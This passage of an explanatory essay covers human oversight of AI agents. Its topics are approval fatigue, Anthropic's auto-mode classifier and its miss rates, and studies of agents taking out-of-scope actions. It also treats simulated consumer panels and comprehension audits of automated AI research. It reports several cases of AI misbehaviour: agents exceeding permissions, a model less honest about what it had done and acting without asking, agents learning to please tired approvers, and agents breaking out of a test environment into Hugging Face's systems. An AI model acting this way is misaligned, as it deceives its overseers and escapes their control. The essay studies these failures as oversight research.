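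Some of those refusals, such as declining travel insurance, may reflect personal preference more than vigilance. The task was also easier than a developer's because the descriptions were in plain language, the participants had no other work to do, and nearly two in five actions were out of bounds. A developer sees terse commands in the middle of another task, and almost all of them are fine.

Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, in a task resembling airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When targets are rare, people need less evidence to decide that nothing is there, and they stop looking sooner.

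Reading commands differs from searching pictures, and Anthropic's testers missed 86%, far more than the 30% that Wolfe's participants missed. Wolfe's participants were looking for the target, while the testers had not been told to look for danger, and many may have treated the prompts as an obstacle to the task they thought they were there to do.

People are more likely to miss an automated system's failures when they have other work to do. In a 1993 flight simulation, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. When the system was consistently reliable, people noticed only about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they noticed about four fifths. People whose only task was to monitor the system did well. Psychologists call this lapse automation complacency, and both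 conditions for it are present when someone busy with other work supervises a coding agent that is usually right.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the larger problem in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But people are poor at watching a process in which little happens, and they lose emergency skills they no longer practise, so a more reliable machine leaves its operator less prepared for its failures.

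The same pattern has appeared in software for years. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews research showing that few phone users pay attention to the permissions an app requests, and that people accept consent dialogs by habit when they look like familiar boilerplate. But the design of a warning matters a great deal, and people do stop for warnings that are rare, clear and usually right. In a 2013 study of web browsers, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

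A company can change how many actions its system refers to a person for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers 500. The busier system refers more of the dangerous actions, but the reviewer may be too tired to read them. Because human attention is limited, it is better reserved for the few actions where it could change the outcome.

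### Handing the decision to a classifier

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by mid-November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as a configuration for health data.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. For riskier ones, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could sway its decision. A fast filter either clears the action or passes it to a slower stage, which reasons before deciding. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

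The second stage reduces interruptions but also reduces safety. In Anthropic's tests for the March account, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With both stages, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

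Some of those 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own systems do catch dangerous actions. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review important changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic benefits if agents run without interruption, and Willison accepted that people click through prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Willison also noted that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Testers let through 86.4%, almost eight times as many. On commands like these, replacing the prompts with the classifier would increase total harm only if agents then attempted about eight times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans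 complete about 25% more pull requests, so an eightfold increase in dangerous actions seems unlikely. A developer who really reads each prompt might let through fewer dangerous commands than the classifier.

Independent tests, the first from April 2026, show that automated approvers do much worse when the danger is less obvious. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as to clear up old jobs on a shared computer. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. The classifier doesn't evaluate every action, but it missed 70% of the unsafe ones it did evaluate. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because that figure comes from ordinary work and their tasks put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

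In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The automated approvers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions, and when the researchers resubmitted them, the number approved varied between 10 and 16.

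Most of these errors came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. More capable classifiers didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, naming whose files or jobs the agent could touch and in which part of the system, and submitted the same actions again.

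| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter approver usually reduces one but increases the other. The effect on the agents was even larger. When the agents repeated all the tasks with one added sentence from the user at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This prevented errors that the approvers had mostly missed. The share of tasks that ended as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

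The researchers took those sentences from the test's answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users may not write such rules, even if invited to. In Yan's experiment, 35 people could set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action one by one. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

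Setting a rule may have reassured people that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that people will state their limits well in advance merely because the software lets them.

### When oversight wears down the overseer

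Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue a task and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can follow. So the user starts taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over months, the user also practices the work less and gets worse at recognizing mistakes in it.

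They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as evidence of success and trains its agents on them, the agents will learn to produce whatever tired users approve. The likely result is confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The same mechanism was behind Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where the constraint was a three-minute limit rather than fatigue.

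The argument has better support for a short-term loss of attention than for a long-term loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits attention fading within hours, but it can't show skill declining over months. For the decline in skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and developers' own accounts. None of this measures how well the same people supervise a coding agent before and after a year of using one.

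The proposed remedies involve both the developers of agents and the organizations that use them. Developers could design software to prompt users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions into one batch for review, or require explicit confirmation before a step with serious consequences. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between supervised and unassisted work, and stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve. The person who approves an action should also not gain from its approval.

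Of the remedies, planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them has the clearest link to the rare-target research. It measures attention directly, as Anthropic's experiment did, and makes dangerous items less rare. Airport screeners see artificial threats in X-ray images for the same purpose. In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards. But planted errors add more prompts, and recording who missed them is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

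One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to watch the work instead of answering prompts, which may be a better use of their attention if they keep watching.

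Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can create unwarranted trust, and that a better interface alone can't fully solve approval fatigue in long sessions or make up for a user who lacks the skills to oversee the system. The results with scope statements give the objection more support than Mitchell and colleagues do, at least for deciding whether an action is within bounds. Those statements worked because they supplied a missing fact that a human approver would also need.

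The last objection is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on inattentive people's approvals would not produce such models.

Oversight also takes work that no remedy removes. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that meaningful review of AI in policing takes the same time, attention and expertise that automation was supposed to free. An officer can't verify a summary of the evidence without more or less redoing the analysis. This applies less to the actions of coding agents, because checking whose files a command would delete is much quicker than writing the program. Human approval can be practical here if the requests are few and show the relevant facts.

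### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

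These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028. An ordinary coding agent belongs to neither group, so Article 14 won't govern most permission prompts.

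The Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that by focusing on providers, the law doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The survey of developers gives another reason to doubt this approach, since those who knew of problems with agents reported less scrutiny than those who didn't.

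Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Its most concrete requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. As with any second review, how much this helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes.

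## Replacing the test panel with simulated consumers

A classifier can replace a developer who has seconds to approve each command. A concept test takes far longer, because a company has to recruit a few hundred people and wait for their answers. Some vendors now instead sell panels of synthetic respondents, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as a consumer would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that one vendor raised $100 million in February 2026.

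### Turning free text into a rating

The simplest way to simulate a consumer is to describe one to a language model, show it a product and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. The models usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5, so the researchers had the models answer in free text and converted each answer to a rating.

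The model receives a consumer's age, gender, income and other details, together with a picture of the product concept. It then writes a short reply about how likely it is to buy the product. A second model converts the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The researchers measure how similar the reply is to each statement, using the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. These similarities differ very little, so they subtract the lowest one from all five before turning them into probabilities:

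Probability of rating r = (similarity to statement r − lowest similarity) / sum of the five differences

Suppose the similarities to statements 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.63. Subtracting the lowest from each leaves 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.13, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that total gives the reply's distribution: 7.5% on 2, 20% on 3, 40% on 4 and 32.5% on 5, with an average of about 4.0. Maier and colleagues averaged the result over six sets of reference statements, then combined the results for all the simulated consumers into one distribution for the product.

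### The test on 57 surveys

They compared these distributions with 57 earlier surveys of personal care products, which had 150 to 400 American respondents each and 9,300 in total. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between GPT-4o's simulated distributions and the real ones rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with the new method.

A company choosing between products cares more about how they rank. Across the 57 products, the average simulated rating correlated 0.72 with the average human one. Human surveys are noisy too, so the researchers randomly split each survey's respondents into two halves and measured how well one half's averages predicted the other's. They call this test–retest reliability, although no respondent took the survey twice. The simulated panel reached 90% of that figure, so the human figure was about 0.8 at most.

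This is a good result, but 90% doesn't mean nearly perfect. Both halves contain sampling noise, so a simulator that predicted each product's true average rating exactly would score above the supposed ceiling. If the halves correlate at 0.8, that simulator would correlate at √0.8, or about 0.89, with either half. On the same figures, the real simulator's correlation with the true averages would be about 0.8.

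The new method also improved the distributions more than the ranking. On ranking, direct ratings from GPT-4o already reached about 80% of the ceiling. When the model was given only a text description of the product, direct ratings reached 90% and the new method 83%. When the researchers left out the consumers' personal details in another run, the distributions matched the human ones even better, but the ranking reached only 50% of the ceiling with the best set of statements. The model now rated everything positively, as people in surveys tend to do, so a realistic distribution doesn't guarantee that a panel can tell good products from bad.

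The researchers tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. It also did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region and ethnicity. Two of the researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive, and the others at the consultancy PyMC Labs. However, a conventional statistical model that used the consumers' details and each product's category, price tier and source did worse. After training on half of the surveys, it reached only 65% of the ceiling on the rest, so the language models were apparently using more than these broad features.

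All of these results concern survey answers rather than sales, because the products were hypothetical. People's intentions predict imperfectly what they buy. If simulated answers correlate 0.8 with survey answers, and survey answers correlate 0.5 with sales, the correlation between simulated answers and sales could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. It is 0.4 if simulated answers are related to sales only through what they share with the survey answers.

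### Trusting, correcting or abandoning a panel

A simulated panel can represent the wrong customers, or it can represent the right ones but give answers they wouldn't give. Tigre and Souto (2026) separate these errors in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* because each needs a different remedy.

Suppose 30% of a company's customers are young, and 30% of the young customers and 10% of the others would buy a product, or 16% overall. In a simulated panel, 60% of the consumers are young, and 40% of the young and 10% of the others say they would buy, so the forecast is 28%. Giving the young their proper weight lowers it to 19%. The remaining three points come from the model exaggerating young people's interest, which reweighting can't correct, so the company needs real customers' answers to the same question.

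Some real answers may not be enough to correct a simulated panel. Tigre and Souto's correction also requires a record of everyone invited to the survey, including those who didn't reply. In their simulations, the average error stayed below 0.03 when the correction accurately modeled either who replies or what they answer. When people's decision to reply depended on the missing answer itself, as when those who dislike a product ignore the survey, the error was about 0.23, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Tigre and Souto advise against correcting the panel in such cases.

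*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to correct simulated answers to questions that no person has answered yet. It uses digital twins, models that each imitate one real person. Even if the twins' answers are wrong, they may show how answers to different questions are related, and the method applies those relationships to the real people's earlier answers. In a test on film ratings by 500 people, this raised the correlation with the real ratings from 0.35 to 0.52. Putting the same earlier ratings into the model's prompt raised it only to 0.41.

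### Twins of real people

Digital twins allow a stricter test, because researchers can check each one against the person it imitates. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used data from 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. The researchers rebuilt 12 behavioural experiments, each comparing two versions of a task. For each experiment, they measured the average effect of the change and checked whether the twins predicted which people would score higher than others given the same version. The table shows four of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

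| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation between person and twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The twins' average effect had the right direction in seven of the 12 experiments and the wrong direction in four, and in one the twins showed no effect. The median correlation between person and twin was 0.028. Even the highest correlation, 0.26, would at most make a survey as precise as one with about 7% more people. These twins ran on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, but in a second study with six models, newer models didn't reliably reduce the need for human data more than older ones did.

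Kinzinger and Hartmann report much better figures. They built twins of 500 members of a long-running German panel and tested them on 183 questions the twins had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best rank correlation was 0.59. Answers to the German questions may have been easier to infer from people's other answers than behaviour in an experiment.

Accuracy scores can also be misleading. These studies give partial credit for near misses, so a twin that always gives a typical answer scores well. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, which Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize, twins with full personal histories scored 74.8%, those with only demographic details 74.6%, and those with no personal information 73.4%. A company that only wants to know which product is more popular needs accurate averages rather than individual predictions, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments the averages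 were often wrong.

### Tests against what people did

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested language models on 2,892 pairs of headlines that a news site had shown to randomly chosen readers. When asked which headline it would click, a small model picked the more popular one 53.7% of the time, and a much stronger model, Opus 5.5, did so 72.1% of the time. Training the small model on earlier click data from the same site helped more, raising its accuracy to 86.5%.

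In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 marketing experiments at a large online retailer. The simulator correctly predicted whether clicks would rise or fall 70% of the time. Always predicting a rise would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real experiment would have matched its original direction only 69% of the time. The simulator tended to predict rises, which were also more common in the real results, so the researchers don't treat the 70% as clear evidence of skill. It also greatly overestimated the effects, though calibrating it on customers' earlier behaviour largely corrected this in the 16 experiments where they tried it.

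At Shopify, *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) had simulated buyers browse 20 online shops before and after a redesign. In 69% of shops, the rate of adding products to carts changed in the same direction for simulated buyers as for real ones. Random guessing would match the direction in at least 14 of 20 shops about 6% of the time.

Fewer tests use actual purchases. In *TwinStore*, Lee (2026), who also developed the software, compared simulated supermarket trips with real households' receipts. The simulated mix of product categories matched the receipts nearly as closely as the households' own earlier purchases did. But the simulated shoppers were given those earlier purchases to work from, so the result shows that they can continue a habit, not that they can judge a new product.

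*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. A model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. For those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

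Simulations can also err towards caution. *Augur* (2026) tested a system that simulates public reactions to product and policy changes. Depending on the model, the system recommended softening the change in 62% to 80% of cases, although softening was right in only 20%.

None of these studies compares a simulated concept test with a new product's later sales, as Urban and Katz did for mock stores.

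### Screening many early ideas

Maier and colleagues suggest using simulated consumers to screen early ideas and keeping human panels for the most promising ones. Even a mediocre simulator could be useful for screening. Suppose, on the earlier bell-curve assumptions, that the simulator's ratings correlate 0.4 with sales and a human panel's correlate 0.5. A company that can afford to test ten ideas on people gains 0.77 standard deviations in sales by choosing the panel's top-rated idea. Choosing the simulator's top-rated idea out of 1,000 gains about 1.3. With that many ideas, the simulator would give the larger gain at any correlation above 0.24.

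Using both the simulator and a human panel is better still. The simulator's top ten ideas are worth about 1.06 on average. If the two panels' ratings correlate 0.8, letting people choose among those ten adds about 0.46, for a total of about 1.5. A human panel can add less at the end when the simulator imitates people more closely.

Smaller firms that can't afford human panels would gain most from simulated consumers. A simulated test also avoids exposing customers to a bad design, and Castelo and colleagues say it takes less than an hour instead of weeks.

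### A simulated panel inside the loop

Those gains depend on the simulator's errors being random noise. A human panel is too slow and expensive to consult 10,000 times overnight, which also limits how closely a loop can fit designs to the panel's mistakes. A simulated panel removes that limit. It can be used to score designs inside the loop instead of checking them afterwards, and the loop will then favour designs that exploit the simulator's errors.

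Developers are already moving toward testing designs on simulated consumers. Castelo and colleagues propose using their simulator as the "inner loop in an automated optimization process" that suggests changes to a shop, tests them on simulated buyers and shows the best to the merchant. Lee's software includes an optimizer that generates store layouts and has simulated shoppers judge the finalists. Lee recommends then testing the options with real customers.

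Some errors that a loop could exploit are known. Jung and An found that the small model, before training on clicks, was biased toward headlines phrased as questions, although questions reduced clicks. A loop that optimized headlines for that model would produce more questions. Chen found that after a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An agent trained on the simulated customers would probably learn to pitch too much.

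A simulated panel can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the product it rates highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the option such a model rates highest achieves nothing. The optimizer finds the region where data are sparse and the model is wrong, and unusual new products lie in such regions.

A second simulator may miss the same errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) finds that a company gains less from combining models that share errors. Training on real behaviour should remove some errors, as it did for headlines, but a design loop could still find the rest.

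These findings make the argument plausible but don't prove it. Chen didn't train a sales agent on the simulated customers, and the other studies mostly tested designs that no loop had optimized against the simulator. In a direct test, a loop would optimize designs against a simulated panel and save the top-scoring design after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. New human respondents would then rate these alongside some unoptimized designs, and where possible the company would also sell the designs.

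A test of the argument should track whether human ratings keep rising, level off or fall. Overoptimization of reward models produced a rise followed by a fall. A growing gap between simulated and human ratings would not be enough to confirm the argument, because selection on any noisy score produces one. The surveys would have to be large, since average ratings of typical products in Maier and colleagues' data differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 reliably takes about 1,600 people per design.

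### AI interviewers with real respondents

A company can also speed up research by having AI interview real customers. *Steve Jobs didn't trust focus groups to inform product design* (McGregor, 2026) describes Conveo, a Belgian startup that raised $50 million in September 2026 and conducts such interviews by video. Its AI adapts the questions to customers' answers and looks for patterns across hundreds or thousands of conversations.

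Co-founder Hendrik Van Hove says people are more willing to give negative feedback to an AI than to a person, though McGregor's article includes no data on this. Simon Shaw, a behavioural scientist at a market research consultancy, considers AI interviews a supplement to human ones. Shaw thinks they extract information without building the trust that gets people to say what they really think.

When an AI interviews real people, their answers are still stated preferences, and a badly designed interviewer could lead them towards the answer a company wants. But real people can dislike a product for reasons no model predicted, so their answers can expose a design that succeeded only by exploiting a simulator's errors.

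## Human review of AI research and model releases

AI companies also use design loops to build better AI. Their models write training code, design experiments and run them, and a person approves the results. If the approver misses a flaw, the next model may inherit it and then help build the one after that.

In May 2026, Anthropic said that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July that Anthropic had reached "step 3" of his scale of AI adoption, where development is automated and people step in only for exceptions.

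Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads, because a share of code doesn't show who decided what to build. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

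By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Since Claude also did the grading, the 26% may be too high or too low. But if it overrated its role equally in both months, that could hardly explain the whole increase.

On this scale, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the person can do this without understanding the work.

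People see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which a person reviews about 50, or one in 2,000. This may be a good use of limited attention, but only if the software ranks the worst cases highest, because people won't see problems ranked below the top 50 or so.

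### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, is becoming automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each fault, the agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving most of its general ability.

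The researchers tested ten faults, and the agents' strongest methods significantly reduced them. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, to tests of behaviour over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it less likely that the methods only raised benchmark scores.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop their own methods. The agents' best methods did better. Eight hours is short for a research project, and the comparison doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's. But a company that wants to correct a fault cares mainly about the best method it can find.

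The agents also did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. If this finding holds more widely, people will contribute mostly at the start of such a loop, by choosing what to measure, and at the end, by deciding whether to use what it produces. Choosing what to measure may matter more. Every fault in the study already had a public benchmark, so the results don't show that the agents could find or correct a fault that nobody had yet described.

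### Judging research without a benchmark

Someone also has to decide which research is worth doing, and benchmark scores can't determine that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make such judgements about AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, labelled using only judgements that the researchers described as strongly confident. Experienced researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

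The 60% score is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, and the best of several guessing models would often score near 60%.

A commenter on an online post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the human researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more effort.

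The researchers' 77% also measures agreement with other researchers, not success at picking useful projects. Their discussions may have corrected misreadings or made people conform, as focus groups can. Testing whether researchers can pick the more useful project would require carrying out both proposals in many pairs and comparing the results. The marketers who chose between adverts were experienced too, and they did no better than chance when their choices were checked against sales figures.

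Finished research is hard to judge too. No program can establish that a new training method is safe. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can establish whether a formal proof is correct, which leaves reviewers free to consider whether the result matters.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing AI researchers' understanding in person. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, in the manner of a thesis defence. The unit they examine is a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes and agent runs. The process has six stages:

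1. Auditors with expert knowledge learn the company's systems, methods and standards.
2. They follow its code changes, experiments and approvals, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention, such as fewer questions to the agents about their work.
3. They choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because of their importance or warning signs. They study the records before telling the people involved.
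4. They hold a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain the work. Staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until staff close the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile.
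6. A review board looks for trends across audits and adjusts the standards.

Staff need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody can. The auditors look for evidence that staff had this understanding when someone approved the work, so studying just before meeting the auditors shouldn't be enough.

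If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90% chance.

Auditing a random sample of contributions can reveal a general loss of understanding, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous contribution. If a company completes 500 contributions in a quarter and audits 17 at random, each has a 3.4% chance of being selected.

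Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of at least 22 audits, with no power to stop anything. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, which is about 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time needed to onboard the auditors and give them access. At the pilot's rate, auditing all 500 contributions would occupy about 45 experts full-time, which explains why the proposal relies on sampling.

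### Would audits improve the decisions?

The case for audits rests partly on evidence that reviewers are stretched. Bodkin and colleagues compared public code from 224 organizations in early 2024 and in the three quarters up to June 2026. In both periods, another person had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, but reviewers' comments per line of code on those pull requests fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and to 36% on pull requests with detected AI use.

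Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. As a rough estimate, multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or up to a third more, on nearly three times as much code. Their effort seems not to have kept pace, though comments could also have become rarer relative to the amount of code because the code needs fewer corrections. None of these data come from inside the leading AI companies.

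In randomized experiments with developers learning a new programming library, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code. This supports the worry about lost skills, though learning a library is a much smaller task than running a research programme. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said of his own work, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

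An audit might change behaviour even if it finds no problems, because researchers who may later have to explain an experiment have a reason to read it beforehand. In a 1996 experiment, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

But understanding research doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. The proposed marking scheme explicitly excludes errors of scientific judgement, so a team could pass by clearly explaining an experiment that was a bad idea. The audit tests whether people can make an informed decision and leaves the decision to the company.

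Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding because nobody has shown it to be adequate. That seems too sweeping for routine checks, since Anthropic's classifier did far better on plainly dangerous commands than the people answering permission prompts. But for choosing between research proposals, the *TASTE* results support Bodkin and colleagues' caution.

The auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a regulator to require the audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. They acknowledge that no company has tried the process and that the marking scheme is immature. A pilot that found no gaps could mean that staff understood their work or that the audit was too weak to detect any gaps.

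### The model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, a pre-release check at OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

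In 2025, OpenAI's managers launched the flattering GPT-4o update when the main evidence against it was some testers' unease. This time, the fault appeared in alignment tests that used the earlier model as a baseline. Those tests did not measure what users liked, so a popular model could still fail them.

OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by saying no. In the selection arithmetic for a final veto, a rejection meant falling back on an average design, but OpenAI could fall back on GPT-6 Astra, whose system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) was less than a month old. Buick's managers had no such alternative when they learned the new Riviera would sell badly, because they had already paid to put it into production.

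The timing probably helped too. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, a model that exceeded its permissions was an obvious danger to the company.

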